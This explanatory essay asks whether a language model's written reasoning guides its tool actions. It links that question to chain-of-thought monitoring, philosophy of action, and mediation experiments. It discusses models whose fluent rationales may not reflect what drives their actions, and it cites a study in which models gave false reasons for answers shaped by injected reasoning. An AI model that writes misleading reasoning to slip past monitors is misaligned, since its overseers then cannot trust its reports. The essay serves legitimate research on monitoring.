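# Whether a language model's written reasoning guides what it does next

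## How a language model writes reasoning and then acts

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes which pieces of text are likely to come next, adds one to the end, and repeats the process with the longer text. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer a question or take an action such as sending an email. This reasoning, which researchers also call the chain of thought, reads much like a person thinking on paper. It includes options and doubts, and often ends with a statement of what the model will do next.

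A model's written reasoning could help cause the action that follows, or the network could arrive at the action through its internal calculations and produce the reasoning alongside it. The difference matters for monitoring, because reasoning text provides more information about an action that depends on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI developers invest in automated monitors that read reasoning text for signs of planned misbehaviour, so that someone can block or review the action.

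### Tokens and forward passes

A model reads and writes tokens, such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Each token has an ID number. OpenAI's (2025) guide to the text format of its open-weight gpt-oss models shows "2 + 2 = 4." as the eight numbers 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19 and 13. The number 17 appears twice because it is the ID for the digit 2. Some tokens only mark structure, such as the start of a message or the end of a request to a tool.

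Nearly all leading models use a network design called the transformer, which the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers; the original 2017 transformer used 512 per token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. Each layer adds something to it, partly by processing that position on its own and partly by drawing on other positions. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream, and the numbers the network computes along the way its activations. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run through the network is called a forward pass.

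Attention is the part that draws on other positions. From the vector at each position the network computes a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, it compares the query there with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

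Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and softmax turns scores into weights. The condition $j \le i$ means that a position can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so whatever the network computes over a user's request stays the same however the text continues.

A forward pass ends in probabilities, and a further step has to pick the token. This step is sampling, normally a weighted random draw, which is why the same question can get different replies. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from an AI company, describes the special case of "temperature 0", where the software always takes the most probable token. Either way the new token joins the sequence and the next forward pass reads the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the whole process in one line, with $S_k$ for the sequence after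 $k$ steps, $\mathcal{M}$ for the model including its random draw, and $\oplus$ for "append":

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

Reasoning text, answers and actions all come out of this one loop.

### Reasoning-trained models and tool calls

At first, people got models to reason in writing by asking them to think step by step. Developers now train models to do it. Korbak and colleagues describe the usual method, which is reinforcement learning. The model writes reasoning and then an answer, the training process scores the answer, and the network is adjusted to favour whatever led to high scores. In its pure form, this method does not score the reasoning, so it favours text that leads to good results, whether or not that text correctly describes how the network reached them.

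According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, developers cannot switch off reasoning in the company's Claude Fable 5.2, though the model may skip it on a simple request. The model can also reason between actions. Users see at most a summary, which a different model writes. The raw reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss is available, but OpenAI advises developers against showing it to end users. The text a person reads under a heading like "thinking" may therefore differ from the text the model reads.

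A language model acts through tools, which are operations that another program can carry out, such as searching the web or editing a file. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. It writes a request with the name of the tool and the details, a program outside the model runs the operation, and the result returns to the model as more text. The cycle repeats until the model writes an ordinary reply. The choice to act is therefore a choice of which token to write next. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to study Qwen3, a family of downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A tool call in Qwen3 opens with one special token, so with reasoning switched off, the model calls a tool if that token is the most probable first token and replies otherwise.

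### An assistant and a full disk

Suppose someone gives an assistant two tools, one that lists folders with their sizes and one that deletes a folder, and types, "My disk is almost full. Please free up some space." The model's input already contains the developer's instructions and a description of both tools. The model writes a line of reasoning saying that it needs to see what is taking up space, then calls the listing tool. The outside program runs the tool and adds the result to the sequence. By far the largest folder is old_backups, which takes up 180 gigabytes and has not changed for two years.

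The model continues its reasoning with "The backups folder is by far the largest, and nobody has touched it in two years". It might then write "so removing it will solve the problem" and call the delete tool with the path of that folder. Or it might write "but deletion is permanent, and the user never mentioned backups", then ask the user a question and wait.

In the first version, the forward pass that produces the first token of the delete call takes one long sequence as input: the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the request, the first line of reasoning, the listing call, the listing itself and the second stretch of reasoning. The earlier reasoning is included only because the software kept it. Anthropic requires developers to send reasoning back unchanged with each tool result. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) likewise tells them to keep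 it until the model gives a final answer, and then to drop it. If the user comes back the next day and asks for more space, a gpt-oss model will read the old messages without the old reasoning, so a worry about backups that appeared only in the reasoning will be missing. Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, keeps the reasoning from earlier turns by default.

The deletion also involves choosing, at different tokens, whether to call a tool, which tool to call, and which folder to delete. These choices can depend on different things. For example, the user never typed the folder's exact path, so it must come from the listing or from reasoning that repeats it.

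### Two routes to the delete call

When the network computes the first token of the delete call, attention reaches every earlier position. It can draw on the request and the listing directly. A plea for space, a delete tool and one enormous old folder may be enough to make the call probable, whatever the reasoning in between contains. This is the direct route, from prompt to action through activations alone. (The listing counts as part of the prompt here, since the model did not write it.)

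The request and the listing can also affect the delete call through the text the model writes. They make certain sentences probable, the model samples some of them, and the sampled tokens then make the delete call more or less probable. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) draws this as a graph with one arrow straight from input to prediction and a second path through the chain of thought. Formal methods for dividing an effect between the two paths start from a graph like this. Both paths are available at every token, and the transcript looks the same whichever one led to the call.

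Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, one layer at a time. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) therefore models a network with $L$ layers as a circuit in which information travels at most $L$ steps. To go further, the network has to produce a token and read it back in at the first layer. Korbak and colleagues likewise note that written tokens are the only way for information to get from late layers back to early ones. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text. But picking out the largest folder in a short list hardly requires a long chain, and judging that one should ask before deleting it perhaps doesn't either.

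### What the cache does and does not remember

The key-value cache may seem to give the model a memory besides the text. Recomputing everything for every new token would be slow, so the software stores the keys and values of all earlier positions in this cache, and later forward passes read from it. Could the cache also hold a decision that doesn't appear in the text and carry it from token to token?

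A model could keep a plan in its cache, but the cache holds nothing that the tokens do not already determine. The network computes the residual stream from the tokens, and computes the cached keys and values from that stream by fixed operations. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the cache from six small models and recomputed everything. When the software always chose the most probable token, the output was the same, token for token, as with the cache. In layers that attend only to a limited window, reconstructing the keys exactly also requires each token's position in the window. Thinking Machines explain that on a shared server, the number of simultaneous requests changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. This may change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable, but it doesn't give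 the model anywhere to store a plan.

In the disk example, suppose that after "nobody has touched it in two years," the network gives "so" a probability of 60 percent and "but" 40 percent. The activations up to this point are the same whichever word is chosen, because the random draw happens afterward, outside the network. The chosen token is the only record of the draw, so it is the only thing that differs going into the next forward pass, and every later difference follows from it. If one word leads to a deletion and the other to a question, that difference came through the written text.

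This argument applies only to sampled choices. If the prompt alone makes the model lean towards deletion, the model doesn't need to write that leaning down, because every forward pass can rebuild it from the prompt or read it from the cache. The argument also doesn't show that "so" and "but" work through their English meaning. Levy and colleagues prefer to regard the tokens as the state of a computation, which a human reader may misread.

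### Two pictures, and mixtures of them

One view is that the written reasoning determines the action. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) calls this "think-then-act", and *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) calls the reasoning in such cases "CoT-as-computation" (CoT stands for chain of thought). In the example, the action would still be undetermined when the model reached the end of the listing, and the sentence about permanence, if it came up, would cause the model to ask a question instead of deleting. This view fits much of how models work. The reasoning is part of the input to the action, models need it to solve hard problems, and training has selected it for leading to good results.

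On the rival view, the network makes its decision separately from the reasoning it writes. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) describes the worry that models write fluent rationales while the computation that matters takes internal pathways. This view also fits how the models are built. A model can still go directly from the prompt to an action after it has written its reasoning, many everyday choices are simple enough for a single forward pass, and a network good at producing plausible text can produce plausible reasons for whatever action it is about to take.

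*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* contrasts think-then-act with "decide-then-explain", where the model outputs the decision first, so the explanation comes too late to affect it. Reasoning-trained models write their reasons first, but this order doesn't show that the reasons guide the action. Decide-then-explain could still be true of these models if their activations had all but fixed the action before the reasons appeared, and different reasons would have led to the same action. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) ask whether models think before deciding on a tool call or decide first.

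Both pictures can be partly right. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points to earlier work by Dutta and colleagues that describes a shortcut and a step-by-step procedure running in parallel inside a model and converging in its later layers. In the disk example, the direct route might determine that the model will delete something, while the written reasoning determines which folder. Or an early leaning might shape the reasoning, which might then strengthen or reverse it. In that case, a researcher could detect the leaning before the reasoning starts and still find that the reasoning makes a difference, so evidence for one picture need not count against the other.

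### Probes, steering, truncation and resampling

A probe is a small classifier that detects a piece of information in a model's activations. Esakkiraja and colleagues record the activations at one layer and one token, label each recording by whether the model went on to call a tool, and fit a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the activations into the probability of a tool call. If a probe succeeded on the disk example before the first word of reasoning, it would show that the coming action can be predicted from the activations at that point, though the network might not use the information the probe detects.

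Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. Esakkiraja and colleagues take the average activations for cases with a tool call and subtract the average for cases without one to get a vector $\mathbf{v}$. While the model runs, they change its activations from $\mathbf{h}$ to $\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$, where $\alpha$ is a chosen strength. If the assistant then deletes when it would otherwise have asked, that direction in the activations can influence the action, at least at that strength.

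In a truncation test, researchers cut off the reasoning text at some point and make the model answer or act at once. If the assistant already deletes the folder when the cut comes right after "by far the largest", it did not need the remaining sentences to choose that action. The test is limited because being cut off is unusual for a model, and it may act differently than it would have if it had finished reasoning.

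Resampling avoids forcing an ending. Researchers keep the text up to some point, let the model write the rest many times, and count how the runs end. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) does this with assistants that come across malicious instructions in the data they read. If some runs from just before the word "so" end in deleting and others in asking, while nearly all runs from just after it end in deleting, then choosing that word removed most of the remaining uncertainty about what the model would do.

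## What it takes for reasoning to guide an action

Resampling can show that a sentence changed what came after it. But a sentence can change an action without guiding it, just as a shout can make someone drop a plate. Philosophers of action have long argued about what it takes for people to act on their reasoning, which they call practical deliberation when it is about what to do. In a human version of the disk example, a technician asked to free up space on a customer's computer reasons that nobody has touched the backups folder in two years, and deletes it.

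### Deliberating about what is up to us

Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people deliberate only about things that are in their own power and could go more than one way. Nobody deliberates about the solstices, which always happen in the same way, or about droughts, which nobody controls. No Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians, because Spartans have no say in it. People do deliberate about medicine and navigation, because the outcome is uncertain and depends partly on what they do.

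Aristotle says deliberation starts from an end the person already has. A doctor takes healing as given and asks what would bring it about, then what would bring that about, until he reaches something he can do now. He then stops inquiring and chooses that act, which is the last step he finds and the first he carries out. If a line of search leads to something impossible, he gives it up. Aristotle defines choice as "deliberate desire of things in our own power" and calls it the efficient cause of action, meaning that it sets the action going. The technician fits this account well, because the customer supplied the end and the technician has to work out how to reach it.

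Not every voluntary act begins this way. Aristotle counts acts done on the spur of the moment as voluntary but not chosen. Deliberation has to take some things for granted. He says that we perceive whether something is bread, and that someone who was always deliberating would "have to go on to infinity".

### Having a reason and acting on it

If the technician also dislikes the customer and would enjoy seeing old files disappear, he has two reasons to delete the folder, and he might act on only one of them. The main argument of Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" depends on this possibility. A person can have a reason for an action and perform the action, but not for that reason.

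Davidson described a reason as a pair of mental states. One is a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, which might be a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim. The other is a belief that this particular action is of that kind. Together they show what the person saw in the action. This pair alone does not explain the difference between "he wanted space and he deleted the folder" and "he deleted the folder because he wanted space". Davidson argued that in the second case the attitude and the belief caused the action. Kietzmann (2022) credits him with making this view, called causalism, dominant in the field, in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*.

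One objection to treating reasons as causes is that a cause and its effect must fall under a law, and no law connects wanting disk space with deleting folders. Davidson replied that some law must cover the two events, but it need not describe them as a reason and an action. A hurricane can cause a catastrophe although no precise law of weather is stated in those terms. The laws behind human action may likewise be neurological or physical. If he is right, finding the neurons that produced an action (or the activations, in a language model) doesn't show that the reason played no part in causing it, because the two explanations may describe the same cause.

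Davidson also accepted that people can be wrong about their own reasons. For example, someone who poisons a man may want to spare him pain and also want him out of the way, and she may be wrong about which motive led her to do it.

### The climber who lets go

A reason can cause an action that fits it and still not be the reason for which the person acted. *On deviant causal chains* (Tännsjö, 2009) quotes an example that Davidson gave in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused him to do so, but he never chose to.

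Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Chains can also go wrong after the action begins. In a case that Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a gunman trying to kill a man misses him widely, but the shot panics some wild pigs, which trample the man to death. The philosopher David Armstrong proposed that the result must come about roughly as the person's practical reasoning laid out. The pigs were not in the gunman's plan, so this proposal points to what went wrong. It helps less with the climber, because that chain goes wrong between his thought and the movement of his hand. Davidson despaired of saying in general what the right kind of causing is.

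The philosopher Brewer argues that in the climber's case "the reason-giving relation is causally irrelevant". The thought loosened the climber's grip because it was horrible, and an equally horrible thought that gave him no reason to let go could have done the same. Tännsjö discusses a related solution by Markus Schlosser, which requires the action to be responsive to the desire, though Tännsjö's subtitle is "no need for a general criterion".

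Responsiveness at least suggests a test, which is whether the action would change if the reasons did. Suppose the climber had realised that letting go would drag him down too. He would hold on tighter if he were acting on his reasons, but he might let go anyway if his hands were shaking.

### Anscombe's non-causal account

Davidson was partly answering Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Her main example is a man working a pump. He moves his arm to pump water, pumps water to fill a house's supply, and fills the supply to poison the people inside. Each answer places the same movement in a wider purpose. If he did not know the water was poisoned, he would still be pumping intentionally, but he could not be poisoning anyone intentionally.

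Anscombe holds that a motive "is not a cause at all". According to Singh's *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, Anscombe thinks a motive interprets an action by showing how it made sense to the person doing it. On this reading, the person's understanding of what he is doing is part of what makes the movement that action, so it can't be a separate event that sets the movement off. Anscombe did not think a better account of causes would solve the climber case. She argued that whatever causal connection someone found, we could still ask whether the person acted for the sake of the end. Singh also cites Sarah Paul's argument that non-causal accounts face a parallel problem.

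On this view, the technician could act for a reason without having rehearsed it. Anscombe thinks it would be absurd to set out most practical reasoning in full, because the point of doing so is to describe an order among purposes, not a psychological process. But the technician could not act for a reason unknown to him. Singh notes that Anscombe denies that anyone acts for a hidden reason, even when psychoanalysis has persuaded the person to accept it, and that most current philosophers disagree with her.

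Her book also contains an example that causalists can use. A man goes shopping with a list, while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys, so the two lists may match word for word. If both lists include butter but the man bought margarine, he made a mistake in his shopping, while the detective made a mistake in his list. Reasoning that guides an action works like the shopper's list, and reasoning that merely accompanies it is at best like the detective's.

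### Intentions that settle a question

Someone can want to do something, and have good reasons to do it, without having decided to do it. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argues that intentions are therefore distinct states that can't be reduced to desires and beliefs. People settle on plans in advance, sometimes choosing between options they find equally attractive. Intentions are also subject to stricter standards than desires. Someone who knows they can't both play basketball and finish a paper today can rationally want to do both, but it would be irrational to intend both.

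Alonso (2017), in *Intending, Settling, and Relying*, distinguishes two ways an intention settles a question. It settles the question in the person's mind, so she stops weighing it and plans around the answer. It also tends to settle the question in the world, because she will normally go on to act. In Bratman's theory, a person tends not to reconsider an intention unless something relevant changes. A desire, by contrast, may influence what she does but leaves the question open. Alonso also describes a limit on what people can intend, which is similar to Aristotle's limit on deliberation. For example, a person can't intend to win the lottery unless she thinks that intending to win would make it happen.

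Settling one question often raises another. Someone who intends to go to a conference has to work out how to get there, and that intention rules out plans that conflict with it. An intention also need not exactly match the action it leads to. Bratman imagines someone playing two difficult video games, one with each hand, who knows that the machines are linked so that he can't hit both targets. He tries for each and hits one. Bratman says the player hit it intentionally but can't have intended to hit it, because he would then equally have intended to hit the other, and intending both would have been irrational.

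### Why thinking cannot always come first

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that people can act intelligently without thinking first. Thinking is itself something people do intelligently or stupidly. If every intelligent action needed earlier intelligent thinking, that thinking would need its own earlier thinking, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin.

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder make a similar argument about reasons in *Deliberation and Acting for Reasons* (2012). Deliberating is itself something people do for reasons. The technician might stop to check the folder's date because he is worried about losing something important. If acting for a reason always required deliberating first, he would have to deliberate about whether to check the date, but first deliberate about whether to do that, and so on. People must therefore perform some actions, including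 some mental ones, for reasons without deliberating first. Arpaly and Schroeder think deliberation helps people who can already respond to reasons do so better, for instance by bringing to mind something they would have overlooked.

The technician who never considers deleting the operating system therefore still has a reason to leave it alone. The same argument applies within deliberation, where people mostly move from one thought to the next without deliberating about the move. Only unreflective processes could carry out these steps, so their role is not an objection to deliberation.

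### Four working conditions

These philosophers disagree about what a reason is, but their arguments yield four conditions to look for when asking whether reasoning guided an action:

1. **Openness:** when the reasoning starts, some question about what to do is still open, so that different reasoning could lead to a different action.
2. **Content:** the considerations affect the choice through what they mean, so that a consideration pointing the other way would tend to push the other way.
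3. **Route:** this influence reaches the action through the weighing of the considerations and the carrying out of the choice, and not by accident.
4. **Settling:** the conclusion closes the question, and the action follows from it unless something relevant changes.

If Brewer is right, the climber fails the content condition, because the thought affected him through how frightening it was. The gunman meets that condition, because he fired for his reasons, but he fails the route condition, because what happened after he fired was a matter of luck.

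Openness and settling both have roots in Aristotle's account. Davidson would not require openness for intentional action. He held that a person who acts on his own wants and beliefs acts freely even if something else would otherwise have made him do the same thing. He accepted that reasons lead to action through their content and by the right route, though he couldn't define that route. His 1963 paper does not treat an intention as a state in its own right, so it has no separate place for settling, which Bratman's account provides.

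Anscombe rejects the content and route conditions as an account of what makes something a person's reason, since both are about causes. Candace Vogler, who follows her, goes further and holds that questions about rationality are not about the thought processes that lead to a decision, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*. On her view, all four conditions could hold of an irrational action or fail for a rational one. Ryle, Arpaly and Schroeder can accept the conditions as an account of guidance by deliberation. They deny only that every intelligent or reasoned action has to meet them.

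An experiment can test the causal conditions more directly than it can test Anscombe's view. If changing a person's reasoning changes what they do, Anscombe can agree that the reasoning made a difference and still deny that making a difference is what made it their reason for acting.

### Early leanings and unfinished explanations

A person may lean towards an action before she starts to deliberate. Suppose a hundred technicians all lean towards deleting the backups folder, and ninety of them delete it. The other ten look inside, find what seems to be the only copy of someone's wedding photos, and ask the customer first. An observer who detected the leaning could predict deletion and be right ninety percent of the time. But perhaps the ninety would also have asked if they had found photos. In that case, what all hundred did depended on what they found, even though the leaning predicted it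 well.

Even a perfectly predictable decision can depend on deliberation. Someone may predict a friend's decision by knowing which arguments will persuade her, and that prediction depends on her deliberating. An early leaning rules out guidance by later reasoning on a question only if it would have led to the same action whatever considerations came up. Even then, the reasoning might still settle a narrower question, such as which folder to delete.

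An explanation can also leave something out without being false. Bridges (2023), in *Beyond 'Rationalism'*, imagines someone who says she drove downtown to get a haircut. Asked why she didn't take the train, she mentions the reduced timetable, which she then blames on the mayor's budget. All of this is relevant to why she drove, and she could go on. Bridges concludes that no explanation of an action is complete in an absolute sense. An explanation fills a particular gap in someone's understanding, and "to get a haircut" is often enough.

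Reasons may also leave a choice partly unsettled. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that people normally face several options, none supported by stronger reasons than the others. He concluded that reasons can't fully explain what people do, so something else, such as a mere want, must explain the rest. Bridges accepts the premise but rejects the conclusion, because the haircut can explain why she drove downtown without explaining why she did that rather than anything else she could have done.

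This defence has limits. If the technician mentions disk space but not his dislike of the customer, the dislike may have added a little to a decision he would have made anyway, or it may have changed the decision. His account is incomplete in both cases, but in the second it also misleads us about why he acted. We can't tell which case we are in just by finding the omission.

### Experiments on human choices

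People sometimes don't notice what decided their choice. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which 52 shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the experimenters asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone said no when asked directly whether it could have mattered. Singh traces much of the current view that people's reasons are often hidden from them to this paper and the work that followed it, and cites Constantine Sandis as a critic of how people interpret its results.

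The shoppers were wrong about what affected their choice. But the stockings were identical, so something other than the stockings' qualities had to break the tie. The study is strong evidence that people misreport what breaks a tie, but much weaker evidence about how they would choose between a sound pair and a torn one.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005) that many people gave reasons for a choice they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26 percent of the switches, and some mentioned features that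 only the rejected photograph had, such as earrings.

This effect, known as choice blindness, shows that people can sincerely give reasons that had no part in their choice. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that the reasons in it affected the choice. But the participants gave their reasons after choosing, so the experiment did not test whether reasons that people consider beforehand can guide their choices.

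In 1983, Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked participants to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. Participants reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp picked up a slow build-up of electrical activity called the readiness potential. Averaged over about 40 movements, it began roughly 550 milliseconds before the muscle moved, while the reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before. Many people concluded that the brain decides first and the conscious decision arrives too late to matter.

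That conclusion assumes that the decision happens when the build-up begins. Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene questioned this in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement* (2012). They modelled the activity leading to movement as a quantity $x$ that changes in small time steps:

$$\Delta x = (I - kx)\,\Delta t + c\,\xi\sqrt{\Delta t}$$

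Here $I$ is a steady push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to the task, $kx$ is a leak that pulls the activity back down, $\xi$ is random noise, and $c$ sets the strength of the noise. The person moves when $x$ crosses a threshold. The push is too weak to get $x$ there alone, so $x$ hovers below the threshold until noise carries it over. Researchers who line up many recordings by the moment of movement therefore select stretches in which the noise happened to drift upwards. The average of these stretches rises slowly, even though the person had not decided to move when the rise began.

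Schurger and colleagues tested the model by playing clicks at random times and asking participants to move as soon as they heard one. If activity drifts up and down, people should respond fastest when a click comes while their activity is already close to the threshold. A slow build-up of activity did precede the fastest responses, even though participants couldn't predict the clicks. The start of a readiness potential therefore does not necessarily mark a decision.

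Libet's result is also hard to apply to deliberation because his participants had already agreed to move. In Bratman's terms, they had settled whether to move and only had to choose when, with no reason to prefer one moment to another. Uri Maoz and colleagues compared this sort of choice with a more serious one in *Neural Precursors of Decisions That Matter* (2019). Participants chose between pairs of charities. In the deliberate trials, their choice could send $1,000 to the charity they preferred. In the arbitrary trials, both charities would receive $500 whichever button they pressed. The researchers found the expected readiness potential before arbitrary choices but not before deliberate ones.

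This is good evidence against extending Libet's conclusion to choices made for reasons. It doesn't prove that conscious reasoning caused the donations, because the brain could prepare for such choices in ways that the readiness potential doesn't reflect. A more direct test would change the considerations a person weighs before choosing and see whether the choice changes. Experimenters can't rewrite a person's thoughts halfway through, but they can rewrite a language model's written reasoning.

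## Making a difference, mentioning everything and explaining correctly

If researchers rewrite a model's reasoning and its action changes, they know that the text made a difference. They don't yet know whether the text was a good account of why the model acted, or whether it left something out. People often use the word "faithful" for all of this, but there are three separate properties:

- **Causal relevance:** a different reasoning text would have led to a different action.
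- **Completeness:** the text mentions every factor that substantially influenced the action.
- **Explanatory faithfulness:** the text, read in its ordinary sense, correctly says why the model took the action.

### Each property without the others

Suppose the disk assistant writes "There is a cloud copy, so deletion is safe" and deletes the backups folder. Without that sentence, it would have asked the user. But any confident sentence ending in "so deletion is safe" would have had the same effect, whether or not it mentioned a cloud copy. The text made a difference, but it gives the wrong reason for the deletion. It also leaves out that the model chose the folder because of its size.

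A model could also mention everything and still explain its decision incorrectly. Say the developer's instructions include a remark that old backups are usually junk, and this remark makes the model more likely to delete the folder. In its reasoning, the model lists the request, the folder's size and age, and the remark, but then dismisses the remark and says the folder's age is the deciding factor. The reasoning includes all the factors but misstates how much they mattered. If the model would have deleted the folder whatever it wrote, the reasoning also made no difference to the decision.

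Or the assistant might write, "The user needs space and this is by far the largest folder, so I'll delete it." This explanation is correct, because the model would have left a smaller folder alone. But writing it made no difference, because the network would have made the same call from the request and the listing, whatever reasoning came before it. The explanation is also incomplete, because it omits an instruction not to bother the user with questions, which raised the chance of deletion from 60 to 90 percent.

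*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) would not count that last text as faithful, because it requires the prompt to influence the answer through the reasoning. A practical reason for this requirement is that if the action doesn't depend on the text, the text may be accurate now but could stop matching the action later.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the cloud-copy case. They gave three reasoning-trained models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that almost always appeared, such as Einstein among the scientists. They then inserted a passage into the model's reasoning telling it to leave that item out. One version gave an absurd reason, a hatred of humans, and another gave a milder one, such as that pseudoscientists had co-opted Einstein's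 name. Qwen3-235B still included the item in 8 percent of lists with the absurd reason and 7 percent with the mild one. The inserted text clearly changed the answer, but the reason seems to have mattered much less than the instruction. DeepSeek-R1 followed the instruction less often, including the item in 26 percent of lists with the absurd reason and 44 percent with the mild one.

The researchers also asked the models why the item was missing. The absurd reason appeared in 18 percent of replies from Qwen3-235B, 5 percent from DeepSeek-R1 and 1 percent from the smaller Qwen3-8B. The other replies gave unrelated explanations, such as a preference for scientists from diverse fields. So a model's later explanation can be wrong even when its earlier reasoning did shape the answer.

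### Dividing an effect between two routes

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applied it to language models, with the reasoning text as the intermediate step between question and answer.

Let $Y(x,t)$ be the probability of the action given prompt $x$ and reasoning text $t$. In the disk example, $x_0$ is the original prompt, and $x_1$ adds a note in the folder listing that says old backups are safe to delete. $T_0$ and $T_1$ are the reasoning texts that the model writes under each prompt. (Sampling makes these vary, so in practice researchers average over many of them.) The formulas are:

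$$\text{total effect} = Y(x_1,T_1) - Y(x_0,T_0)$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(x_1,T_0) - Y(x_0,T_0)$$

$$\text{effect through the text} = Y(x_1,T_1) - Y(x_1,T_0)$$

Suppose the assistant deletes the folder with probability 0.1 under the original prompt. If the researchers add the note but paste in the old reasoning, the probability rises to 0.3. If they let the model write new reasoning with the note in view, it rises to 0.9. The total effect of the note is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, of which $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$ is direct and $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$ comes from the change in the written reasoning.

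The middle quantity, $Y(x_1,T_0)$, combines the new prompt with the reasoning that the model would have written under the old one. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains that its equivalent in medicine is hard to measure because researchers would need to observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. With a language model, researchers can paste the old reasoning in after the new prompt.

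Pearl defines the indirect effect slightly differently, as $Y(x_0,T_1) - Y(x_0,T_0)$, which keeps the original prompt and changes only the text. Suppose the probability of deletion is 0.5 with the new reasoning but without the note. Pearl's indirect effect is then 0.4, and adding the direct effect of 0.2 gives 0.6, while the total effect is 0.8. The remaining 0.2 appears only when the note and the new reasoning are present together.

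Pearl describes a drug that works only with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug. The drug's direct effect is zero, because it is calculated with the amount of aspirin the patient would take without treatment, which is none. If aspirin alone does nothing, the indirect effect is also zero, yet the patient recovers. The formulas above avoid this gap by counting the joint effect as part of the text's effect. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) calls the resulting parts the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect. How much of an effect a study attributes to the reasoning therefore depends partly on which formula it uses.

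The text can carry an effect of 0.6 without mentioning the note. For example, the note might lead the model to write more about the folder's age and less about the risk of losing data. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* found this kind of influence using Pearl's version of the formula. In its experiments, the prompt included a hint that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. The reasoning texts that did not mention the professor were then pasted after the original question. In three small models, these texts still had a significant effect on the probability of the professor's answer. When the hint was an answer key in the question's metadata, more of the effect was generally direct. In the larger, reasoning-trained Qwen3-32B, the reasoning written under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

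### Early leanings, backup routes and sufficient beginnings

As with the hundred technicians, the reasoning may contribute to a deletion even when the deletion can be predicted before the reasoning starts. An early leaning toward deletion could make the model likely to write "nobody has touched it in two years", and that sentence could then make deletion likely. If the leaning acted only through that sentence, its direct effect would be zero, and replacing the sentence would prevent the deletion.

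If a model takes the same action after its reasoning is deleted, that is also weak evidence that the reasoning didn't guide the action. When a hospital loses mains power, a generator keeps the lights on, even though the mains was powering them before. Similarly, a network that normally uses its reasoning may fall back on the prompt when the reasoning is missing. Researchers who disable parts of a network often find that other parts compensate, which they call self-repair. The prompt and the reasoning may also both guide the action all along, with either one enough to produce it.

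Researchers can learn more by replacing the reasoning with a contrary argument than by removing it. Suppose the assistant deletes the folder in 90 percent of runs with its own reasoning and in 90 percent with none, but in only 20 percent when researchers substitute an argument for asking first. The text is then causally relevant, even though removing it didn't change the deletion rate. This result still doesn't show whether the deletions in ordinary runs came through the reasoning or directly from the prompt. To find out, researchers could try to weaken the direct route, for instance by stopping the final step from attending to the prompt, and check whether the reasoning alone is enough to produce the deletion.

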